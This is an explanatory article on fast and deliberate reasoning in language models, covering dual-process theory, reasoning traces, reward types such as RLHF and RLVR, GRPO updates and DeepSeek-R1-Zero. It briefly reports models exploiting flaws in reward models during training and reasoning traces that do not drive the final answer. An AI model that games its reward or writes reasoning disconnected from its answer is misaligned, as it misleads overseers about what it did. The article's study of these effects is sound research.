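# Fast and deliberate reasoning in language models, and how the type of reward shapes it

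## Background: two ways of thinking and two kinds of reward

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can answer a request immediately or write out some reasoning first. In the later stages of training, developers influence which of these it does by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes a program can work out the score by checking the answer against a known solution. Many everyday requests have no such solution, so the score has to come from a judgement of quality. The kind of score affects how much reasoning a model learns to write and whether that reasoning improves the answer.

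Take a well-known puzzle first. Together a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, which is wrong, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. A written solution might call the ball's price b. The bat then costs b + 1.00, the two together cost 2b + 1.00 = 1.10, and b comes to 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents, and anyone can confirm it by adding $0.05 and $1.05. (The puzzle is famous enough that a current model may simply have the answer by heart, so it serves here as an illustration and not as a test.)

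Suppose someone asks for a week of dinners for two people, one of them vegetarian, on a small budget. A model that answers at once might list seven plausible dishes, from pasta on Monday to a vegetable pie on Sunday. A model that writes out some reasoning first might note that the two people can't share a chicken stew, that the coriander for Monday's curry will wilt before Friday, and that one pot of lentils can cover two evenings. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) names meal plans among the open-ended tasks that people routinely reason about. The second model's plan is probably more useful, but nobody can establish that with a calculation. A quite different plan might be just as good, and two readers may well disagree about which they would rather cook.

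### Dual-process theory

Psychologists have long distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and they call theories based on this distinction dual-process theories. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, trace the ones about reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s, starting with a 1975 paper by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. Wason and Evans separated the process that produces a person's answer from the conscious reasoning the person gives to support it. Their model predicted that people explaining their own solutions would mostly be rationalising. In a follow-up experiment, separate groups were told that different solutions to the same reasoning problem were correct, and each group had to justify the solution it was given. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had been told was correct, and were generally confident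 in those reasons. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, counts the 1975 paper among the work suggesting that people often use conscious reasoning to make up explanations for behaviour that unconscious processes control.

Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for the two sets of properties that different theorists had proposed, and Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them widely known. In Kahneman's account, System 1 is fast, automatic and often emotional; people use it to complete a common phrase or read a billboard. System 2 is slow, effortful and conscious, and people need it to multiply 17 by 24. Evans and Stanovich now prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because "system" suggests that exactly two systems in the brain are responsible, which is a stronger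 claim than most theorists want to make. They sort the usual properties as follows.

| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Needs no working memory; autonomous | Needs working memory; supports hypothetical thinking |
| Typical correlates | Fast | Slow |
| | High capacity | Limited capacity |
| | Parallel | Serial |
| | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| | Automatic | Controlled |
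| | Associative | Rule-based |
| | Tied to context | Abstract |
| | Biased responses | Normatively correct responses |
| | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

For Evans and Stanovich, only the first row defines the distinction. Working memory is the small store in which a person holds information while using it, and hypothetical thinking means considering a supposition while keeping it separate from beliefs about what is true. The properties in the other rows tend to accompany one type or the other but don't have to. Speed, the property most people associate with the theory, is one of these correlates, so a process can be fast without being Type 1. Accuracy is another, since intuition can be right and deliberation can be wrong.

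Theorists also disagree about how the two types interact. In some accounts they run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, hold that the intuitive process first supplies a default answer, which reflection may or may not then change. The bat-and-ball puzzle fits this second account. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made it the first item of a three-question test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them undergraduates, 33% got none of the three right and 17% got all of them right. Frederick found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents in the margins of the answer sheets, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer themselves.

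Frederick also observed that respondents did much better on a problem of the same form in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is identical (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no round number comes to mind, so people have to calculate. University students can do the arithmetic in the bat-and-ball problem, so those who get it wrong seem to have answered without deciding to work it out.

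### Tokens and reasoning traces

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network processes everything so far, meaning the request and whatever the model has already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. If π stands for the model, x for the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

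π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In a standard model, each of these runs passes through the same fixed stack of layers, so a hard token gets about as much computation as an easy one, though the amount grows somewhat as the text gets longer. If the reply to the bat-and-ball question has to begin with the price, the model must therefore do the whole calculation while processing the question. If it writes the equation first, it gets an additional run of the network for every token of the equation. It also leaves intermediate results in the text for later runs to use. For example, once it has written "2b = 0.10", it only has to halve 0.10.

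The text that a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought or its thinking. Markers usually separate the trace from the answer so that software can remove it before anyone scores or reads the response. The traces in Bhaskar and colleagues' main experiment averaged about 260 tokens, whereas mathematics problems often take thousands. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback, Lambert groups long traces with other methods that improve a model's performance by using more computation while it generates text, such as sampling several responses to the same question. Generating more tokens always uses more computation, but it doesn't guarantee better performance, and Lambert calls the extra tokens wasted energy when they bring no improvement.

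Lambert gives an example from outside mathematics, comparing how two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek respond to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3 writes the poem straight away. DeepSeek R1, which the company trained to reason, first writes a trace. The trace includes images ("gilded bowl", "crystal globe"), possible verbs for the way a goldfish moves, the contrast between the small bowl and the fish's sense of freedom, and reminders to check the rhythm and avoid clichés. The poem then opens with a gilded bowl and a crystal globe. This overlap suggests that the poem drew on the trace but doesn't prove it, just as a person's explanation doesn't prove how they reached an answer. A trace counts as deliberate reasoning only if the final answer depends on it, and the text alone can't show whether it does.

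### Three training objectives

Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train it to imitate examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning tends to come next. The model writes its own answers to a prompt instead of imitating supplied ones, a scorer gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring answers more probable. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares several answers to the same prompt. For questions with a correct answer, Lambert describes a simple cycle: sample many answers, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and return to the same questions. Such training can go over its questions hundreds or thousands of times, while training by imitation makes one or two passes over its examples.

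The scorer comes in two main forms. A verifier is a program, or sometimes a small model, that checks an answer against the known solution. A reward model is itself a language model, which developers have trained on human preferences. People see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen response the higher number. In the usual formulation, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other:

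P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of one point means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of beating the other, and a gap of zero means each has a 50% chance. A score means little by itself, so a 3.4 for a meal plan indicates only that the plan should usually beat one with a 2.4 for the same request.

Bhaskar and colleagues compare two established methods with one of their own. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it against a verifier, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were the first models to use it successfully on a large scale. The proposed method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), combines the two. In the table, x is the prompt, z the trace, y the final response, y* the known correct answer, and r(x, y) the reward model's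 score. The expression 1{y = y*} equals 1 if the response matches the correct answer and 0 if not. E is the average over prompts and everything the model might write in reply.

| Method | What the model writes | What training maximises | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | response y | E[r(x, y)] | reward model |
| RLVR | trace z, then response y | E[1{y = y*}] | verifier |
| RLMT | trace z, then response y | E[r(x, y)] | reward model |

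Under the RLVR objective, a model that answers 5 cents to the bat-and-ball question in three samples out of ten has an average reward of 0.3, and training aims to raise that towards the maximum of 1. RLHF and RLMT have no such maximum for the meal plan, because a reward model could, in principle, always score another plan higher. All three formulas are simplified and leave out a penalty that training runs often add for drifting too far from the starting model, which helps to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the scorer.

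The methods differ in what the scorer measures and in whether the model must write a trace. RLHF and RLVR differ in both, so a difference in their results could come from either. On paper, RLMT differs from RLHF only in the trace and from RLVR only in the score, though in practice the prompts usually change along with the score. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained models with the fourth combination, a verifiable reward without a trace, on mathematics prompts. A verifiable reward does not require a trace, although the two very often appear together. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the name RLVR, defines the method by its scoring function alone.

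In RLVR and RLMT, the model has to write a trace z, but the score does not depend on it. Training reinforces a trace only because the response after it scored well. A careful derivation and a page of padding get the same reward if both end in "5 cents".

### From exact answers to preferences

Verifiability comes in degrees, although the contrast between verifier and reward model suggests that a task either has a checkable answer or doesn't. Exact matching is the simplest case. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the primes below 20 and put its final number in a box. A short pattern-matching rule extracts the number, and the reward is 1 if it is 77. Even exact matching takes some care, since a crude rule would reject "$0.05" where the stored answer is "5 cents".

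Many different programs can do the same job, so developers check code by running it on inputs with known correct outputs rather than by matching it to a single right answer. For a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, Lambert shows three such unit tests, which check the values at positions 0, 1 and 10. The reward may be all or nothing, or the share of tests the program passes. A few lines of code can also check whether a reply follows a precise instruction, such as staying under a hundred words. Because of cases like these, Lambert's group changed the planned name of its method from reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards to "verifiable" rewards. A function can check an output even where nobody has written down the one true answer, though it checks only what its author thought to test.

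A correct answer is harder to check when it can be phrased in many ways, because a string comparison would fail too often. Some researchers therefore use a small model to decide whether a response agrees with the reference answer, though this model can make mistakes. Others score a response by its similarity to a reference text, for example with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that comes from machine translation. This check is much weaker for open-ended tasks, since an excellent meal plan may share almost no phrases with the reference plan.

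Rubrics use only a list of criteria, with no reference response. In one version that Bhaskar and colleagues describe, language models both write the checklist and score the response against it. A pure preference score doesn't use a list of criteria either. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where the reward model has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness in a single number, without a definitive answer for comparison.

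Parts of one request can fall at different points among these. A program can count the dinners in the meal plan and, if it has a price list, add up the prices. A small model can probably identify dishes that contain meat, and a grader can use a rubric to check whether the plan uses up its leftovers. Whether the two people would enjoy the meals is a matter of preference, and a developer who scores only the parts a program can count leaves out most of what they wanted.

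## How well the two-system picture fits language models

Researchers apply the System 1 and System 2 labels to language models in different ways. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary language models such as GPT-4 to System 1, and models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, to System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls GPT-4 a System 2 machine because it writes its answers token by token, and reserves System 1 for programs that return a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one pass or a few. Both usages are partly justified, because each label covers several properties and a language model has only some of them.

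### The properties one by one

Speed has the clearest counterpart in language models. A model that answers the bat-and-ball question directly generates a few tokens, while one that first writes out the algebra may generate a hundred, so the direct answer arrives sooner on the same hardware. The response with a reasoning trace is slower only because it is longer, and a small model might well finish its trace before a much larger one finishes a paragraph.

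Mental effort in people corresponds only partly to computation in language models. A long trace uses more electricity and costs more money than a short answer, and several developers offer a setting called reasoning effort, which users can adjust from none to high. But people also tend to avoid mental effort, which psychologists use to explain why someone keeps the first answer that comes to mind. Nothing in the way a model generates text creates a similar tendency. It writes as much as its training and settings make probable, which can mean several pages about an easy sum.

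An automatic process runs whenever something triggers it, without needing attention or control. A language model produces every token this way, whether in a reasoning trace or a direct answer, so automaticity doesn't distinguish the two ways of answering. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, point out that nothing about generating the next word is deliberate, even when a model reasons in writing. In their view, the resemblance to System 2 comes from repeating this step, which lets the model divide a problem into parts and solve them in turn. A person may stop and think because of a sudden doubt, whereas training and the user's settings mostly determine how much reasoning a language model writes, though developers have begun to train models that adjust the amount themselves.

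Working memory matters most, because Evans and Stanovich make it part of their definition. Hagendorff and colleagues compare the text in front of a model to the notepad on which a person does sums. The comparison works well for intermediate results but less well otherwise. Human working memory holds a few items for a short time, while a model can refer back to thousands of tokens, word for word. Both ways of answering use the text as memory, since even a model that answers directly needs to read the question. They differ in whether the model can also consult intermediate results it has written.

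The definition also mentions hypothetical thinking. A line in a trace might be worded as a supposition, such as "if the ball cost 10 cents, the total would be $1.20, which is too much". The line alone doesn't show that the network keeps the supposition separate from what it represents as true.

The remaining feature is proneness to bias. People answer many questions correctly in a split second. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) gives the examples of half of $100 and the city where the Statue of Liberty stands. Finding out whether models that answer directly make the same errors as people requires experiments.

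### Trick questions with and without written reasoning

Earlier researchers had given GPT-3 the three puzzles from Frederick's test word for word, but those puzzles and their solutions may have been in the model's training text. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore prepared 200 new questions, fifty of each of four types. Three types are modeled on Frederick's puzzles, and the fourth is modeled on an old trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

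| Type | Example | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More than" | A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more. What does the camera cost? | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Matching numbers | If 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people need for 4 jackets? | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Doubling | A bat colony doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. When is the cave half full? | Day 30 | Day 59 |
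| False premise | Which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia, located in Madrid? | Antoni Gaudí | The church is in Barcelona |

Researchers gave OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, questions that each had a tempting wrong answer, and gave four questions each to 455 people. They sorted the responses into correct answers, intuitive errors (the tempting answer) and atypical errors (any other wrong answer). The results, published in a journal in 2023, are now historical because newer models have long since replaced all of those tested.

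On the 150 number puzzles, people gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time. The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because they didn't understand the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". The largest versions of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 70% to 90% of the time. The best of these, davinci-003, gave it 80% of the time and was correct only 5% of the time. The error was much less common in the ChatGPT models. ChatGPT-3.5 made it 15% of the time and answered 59% of the puzzles correctly, while ChatGPT-4 never made it and answered 96% correctly. Models apparently had to be fairly capable before they made the same mistake as people, and they stopped making it as they became more capable still.

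ChatGPT-3.5 also wrote out some reasoning in 97% of its responses, and ChatGPT-4 in about 85%, whereas GPT-3 had replied with a phrase or a sentence. To test whether this reasoning caused the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues first prompted davinci-003 to use algebra. All its responses then contained reasoning. Intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because many of the solutions contained other errors.

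They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, which eliminated the written reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from none to 10%. If answering without written reasoning were enough to produce System 1 behaviour, including its typical mistakes, intuitive errors should have risen much more.

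Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the newer models had well-developed intuitions, perhaps because they had seen many similar puzzles in training. They showed that such an intuition is easy to produce by placing solved examples before each question. Davinci-003's accuracy on the matching-numbers type rose from 2% to 92% after two examples, and on the doubling type from 12% to 92% after seven. The "more than" type needed more examples, reaching about 78% after thirty. Answering these puzzles doesn't require much reasoning. To solve the jackets puzzle, a model only has to repeat the duration in the question, and to solve the bats puzzle, it only has to subtract one from the duration.

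A memorised recipe is a weaker explanation for the results on the false-premise questions, because these vary much more in wording and subject. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly without written reasoning, compared with 26% for people and 18% for davinci-003. Ignorance doesn't explain davinci-003's errors, because Hagendorff and colleagues counted "Antoni Gaudí" as an intuitive error only if the model could correctly locate the church in a separate conversation.

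These findings weaken the case for equating a missing reasoning trace with System 1. The equation can still serve as a definition, and Hagendorff and colleagues use it that way when they describe correct direct answers as good intuition, much as psychologists would describe a chess master's quick move. But a System 1 label based only on the missing trace no longer predicts whether the answer will be wrong.

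### Training each style separately

Tests built from trick questions also favour deliberation from the start, since the intuitive answer is always the wrong one. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to remove this advantage with 2,000 questions that each had an acceptable answer in both styles. An expert wrote one example for each of ten mental shortcuts from Kahneman's book, GPT-4o generated the rest, and the expert revised about a fifth of the responses. One question concerns whether a fasting diet works. The intuitive answer calls the diet obviously effective and points to the celebrities who follow it, while the deliberate answer considers scientific evidence, individual health and whether people can keep it up. (Acceptable is a generous word for some of the intuitive answers.)

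The deliberate answers were at first much longer, so a model trained on them might have learned only to write more. Ziabari and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers of very unequal length, which brought the averages to 82 tokens for the intuitive style and 84 for the deliberate one. They then trained two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, one to prefer each style. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The table gives each version's accuracy in per cent.

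| Benchmark | Kind | Starting model | Intuitive version | Deliberate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | arithmetic | 97.7 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| AddSub | arithmetic | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| AQuA | arithmetic | 48.8 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| SingleEq | arithmetic | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| SVAMP | arithmetic | 80.5 | 78.0 | 85.4 |
| Coin flip | symbolic | 94.2 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
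| Last letters | symbolic | 84.0 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| CSQA | common sense | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA | common sense | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

The deliberate version beat the intuitive one on all eight arithmetic and symbolic benchmarks. Its lead was 17 points on SingleEq but under half a point on MultiArith and coin flips. Training on paragraphs about diets and job interviews had a surprisingly large effect on arithmetic scores. The intuitive version did better on both tests of common sense. The same version won each benchmark with a second training method, SimPO, and with a second model, Mistral 7B.

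The intuitive version's advantage on common-sense questions is slight, however. It gained 1.4 points over the starting model on CSQA and 0.7 on StrategyQA, which has questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop. Deliberate training lowered the model's StrategyQA score, which accounts for most of the gap between the two versions on that test. With SimPO, that gap shrank to about a third of a point. The scores support the modest claim that a deliberate style doesn't help everywhere and can sometimes hurt.

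Neither version gives strictly fast answers, because both learned from paragraphs of about eighty tokens. The training varied the manner of the answer. The deliberate version used more hedging words such as "might" in arithmetic and common sense, and its token probabilities indicated less confidence. It also wrote more when the researchers prompted it again for its answer in the required form, so extra length may still account for part of its success.

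Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven versions on mixtures of the two styles, and accuracy changed steadily as the proportions shifted. This fits awkwardly with a division into two types. Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of processing, which differ in kind, from modes, which are styles within reflective thinking that vary along a continuum. On their terms, the trained versions look more like modes. But graded mixtures of training examples might well produce graded results even if the network used two distinct processes, so the experiment can't rule them out.

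### Reasoning effort and nudges

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment that used more recent models and varied the reasoning itself. Agents, here meaning language models that operate a web browser on a user's behalf, shopped in a simulated online grocery store. They chose one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. Some saw a neutral page, while others saw a nudge, which is a change in presentation that steers a choice without ruling anything out. The nudge was either a preselected product or a note that one product had the category's highest customer satisfaction.

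Halimeh and colleagues predicted from dual-process theory that more reasoning would weaken the effect of a preselected default, which works on people who don't stop to think, and strengthen the effect of a social endorsement, which works on people who take the information in. They tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. In all, 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices. They varied which product they nudged agents towards, so an agent that ignored the nudges would pick the nudged product about half the time.

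| Condition | Chose the nudged product, no reasoning | Chose the nudged product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected default | 92% | 86% |
| Social endorsement | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions held on average, but the models differed widely. Measured in odds, high reasoning roughly halved the effect of the default and increased the effect of the endorsement by about 70%. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time instead of 84%, so the default no longer influenced it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the endorsement in 99% of cases instead of 91%, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the endorsed product every time at both settings, so reasoning could not have raised its rate.

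The endorsement result is convincing, but its dual-process explanation is less so. If an endorsement takes effect through reflection, agents with reasoning switched off should have been fairly resistant to it, yet they followed it 96% of the time. Following it also may not be a bias, because customer satisfaction is a sensible basis for choosing between two similar cartons of milk when the agent has no instructions about which to buy. The default result is easier to interpret, since preselection tells a shopper little about quality. The experiment does establish that more reasoning changed what influenced the agents without reliably making them harder to influence. It compared only the two extremes of the effort setting, so it doesn't show what happens in between.

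### Whether the properties belong together

Speed, automaticity and error thus don't always occur together in language models. Some psychologists argue that the same is true of people. *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (Keren and Schul, 2009) questions both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Its main objection, as Evans and Stanovich summarise it, is that researchers don't always observe the listed properties together. A process might be fast but follow a rule, or be conscious but have little control over what the person does. If the properties don't form clusters, we can't call a process "System 1" because it is fast and then assume that it is also automatic and biased.

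Evans and Stanovich agree that the properties don't always occur together, and each had criticised the two-system lists before Keren and Schul did. But they deny that this refutes the theory, because it requires only the defining features to be present. Stanovich and Toplak (2012), in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, likewise complain that critics have mistaken long lists of descriptive terms for a theory in which every property must appear.

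For people this is a reasonable defence. It helps less with language models, which match the defining features only partly at best, because every token is automatic and both ways of answering draw on the text in front of the model. Properties that usually occur together in people may also separate in models. *Decoding Stumpers* (Goldstein, Havin and colleagues, 2023) describes an example involving riddles that depend on a single insight. In one, Alex is a blood relative of Bobbie, and Bobbie of Charlie, but Alex and Charlie are unrelated, which is possible if they are Bobbie's parents. People solved 38% of the riddles, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved 58% on average. When choosing between two solutions, people were always right if they had already solved the riddle, and right 64% of the time if they hadn't. Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so recognising a solution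 was apparently harder for them than finding one, whereas people usually find it easier.

A better reason for keeping the distinction is that it can describe behaviour without making any claim about mechanism. Halimeh and colleagues explicitly take this position, treating the effort setting as a stand-in for the two modes of thinking without claiming that agents have two cognitive systems. Used this way, "fast" and "deliberate" name conditions that experimenters can set up and compare. Experimenters can then test predictions from psychology, some of which turn out to be right. But a written trace shows only that the model used more computation, and researchers have to check separately whether the answer is more accurate, less biased or even connected to the trace.

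### Three measures of deliberation

Researchers can measure how much a model deliberates in at least three ways. The simplest measure is trace length, since a program can count tokens. Length is a fair guide to how much computation an answer takes, but not to its quality, because repetition and padding raise the count just as useful steps do. Answers of equal length can also use very different reasoning, as the two styles in Ziabari and colleagues' training data show.

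Visible checking and revising is harder to count. A researcher can search a trace for phrases such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively", which Li and colleagues report as typical of OpenAI's o1 and o3, or ask another language model to mark the places where an earlier step is tested or changed. But a model can learn to write these phrases without checking anything. Li and colleagues describe how the developers of Marco-o1 added the words "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes! I need to rethink from scratch" to reasoning steps when constructing long traces. These words appear whether or not there was a mistake, so counting them would overstate how much checking took place.

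The remaining measure is whether changing the trace changes the answer. An experimenter can cut a trace short or insert an error, let the model continue, and compare the final answer with the original. This comes closest to measuring deliberate reasoning, in which the answer depends on the written steps. But if the answer stays the same after an error is inserted, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the error. Removing the trace altogether instead tests whether the model could have reached the answer without it.

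Length and visible checking can classify the same response differently, as ChatGPT-3.5's answer to the bat-cave puzzle shows. The model called the original population P, wrote the full cave as 2^60 × P, halved it, took a logarithm to base 2 and arrived at day 59. The response counts as deliberate by length because it runs to well over a hundred tokens, when one sentence could have explained that the cave was half full the day before it was full. It doesn't count as deliberate by visible checking, because the model never tested the result or considered the tempting answer of 30.

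ChatGPT-3.5 may not have needed the algebra to reach its answer, since Hagendorff and colleagues found that it did about as well on the number puzzles when it could not write any reasoning. They did not edit this response to test whether the answer depended on the trace. A direct test would be to change "60 − 1" to "60 − 2" near the end of the trace and let the model finish. If it then answered 58, the answer would depend on the trace, even if the model could have reached 59 without one.

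## How checking answers teaches a model to reason at length

Although RLVR scores only the final answer, it also changes the reasoning trace, because the model writes both as one sequence and the algorithm adjusts the probability of the whole sequence. If responses with long traces are correct more often, training makes long traces more common. Researchers disagree about how much of the growth in trace length this effect explains in real training runs, and about whether the reward gives a model any reasoning ability it lacked before.

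### One GRPO update

Suppose a model writes eight responses to the bat-and-ball puzzle. Four work through the algebra first. Two of these reach 5 cents and the other two go wrong on the way. The remaining four give a price immediately, and all of them give 10 cents. The verifier scores each correct response 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO then turns each reward r into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

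A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

With two correct responses out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Responses | Rewards | Advantages | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with long traces | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.73, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.58 |
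| Four short ones | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | −0.58 |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lower the probability of every token in a response with a negative one. It limits how far a single update can go. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, in both the trace and the answer. This is one way a model can end up with correct answers and traces that don't contribute to them.

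Nobody rewarded length in this example, but the update favours it. Suppose the four long responses all begin with "Let" and the four short ones with "10". Two responses push the probability of "Let" up by 1.73 each and two push it down by 0.58 each, for a total of +2.31. The total for "10" is −2.31. The next time the model sees the puzzle, it is somewhat more likely to start on the algebra. (This leaves out a division by length that many versions of GRPO include, which comes up below.)

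The same calculation works for any group. If q is the share of responses with long traces, and p_long and p_short are the success rates with and without them, then

average advantage of long traces = (1 − q) × (p_long − p_short) / standard deviation

In the example, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0) / 0.433 = 0.58. The sign depends only on which kind of response is correct more often, so if the short answers had been correct more often, the same algorithm would have made traces rarer.

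A group in which every response gets the same reward has no such effect. If all eight are wrong, every reward and the mean are 0, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are correct. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A hard question can therefore contribute nothing for a long time. A model that solves it once in a hundred attempts will produce at least one correct response in only about 15% of groups of sixteen. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists groups with identical rewards among the common ways a run loses its training signal.

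### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of this kind of training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, though much stronger models have since replaced it. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO without first having it imitate worked solutions. R1-Zero is distinct from R1, the assistant DeepSeek released after several additional stages of training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted, rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether a mathematical answer matched the known one or a program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided reward models because it had found that language models learn to exploit them in large training runs. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the run lasted 10,400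 steps.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled sixteen responses to each problem and took the most common answer. (Some accounts, such as ARC Prize's analysis, give 71% for the single-response score because they use the first version of the paper.) On the MATH benchmark, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy at the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there.

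The responses also grew steadily longer. Ten words that DeepSeek's experts associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. In one response the paper highlights, the model stops partway through its algebra, writes "wait" and "aha moment", and starts the problem again. DeepSeek concluded that developers don't have to teach a model how to solve problems, because with the right incentives it develops strategies on its own.

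The prompt instructed the model to reason before answering, and the format reward reinforced this, so the accuracy reward can explain only the growth and content of the traces, not their existence. The word counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the list includes "but" and "however", and a longer text contains more of almost every word. The surge in "wait" is more specific, but it began shortly before step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Length and accuracy both jumped at that step, which the paper attributes to the higher limit.

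### Why the traces grew

The worked example suggests that traces grew partly because longer ones led to more correct answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to another reason in the GRPO formula. The version it examines averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, which amounts to dividing each response's advantage by its length.

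Suppose that a short wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle has 10 tokens and a long wrong one has 400, and both have an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token −0.058 in the short response and −0.00145 in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Correct responses with the same positive advantage get more reward per token when they are short, so the division favors short correct answers.

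The effect on average length therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that difficult training questions increase length until the model can solve most of them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that high accuracy then reduces length.

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on questions from MATH. They compared GRPO with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length. Responses grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter, and its accuracy was no lower. Dr. GRPO only removes an accidental incentive and, unlike some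 later methods, doesn't penalise length, so the growth that remained probably reflects a real advantage of writing more.

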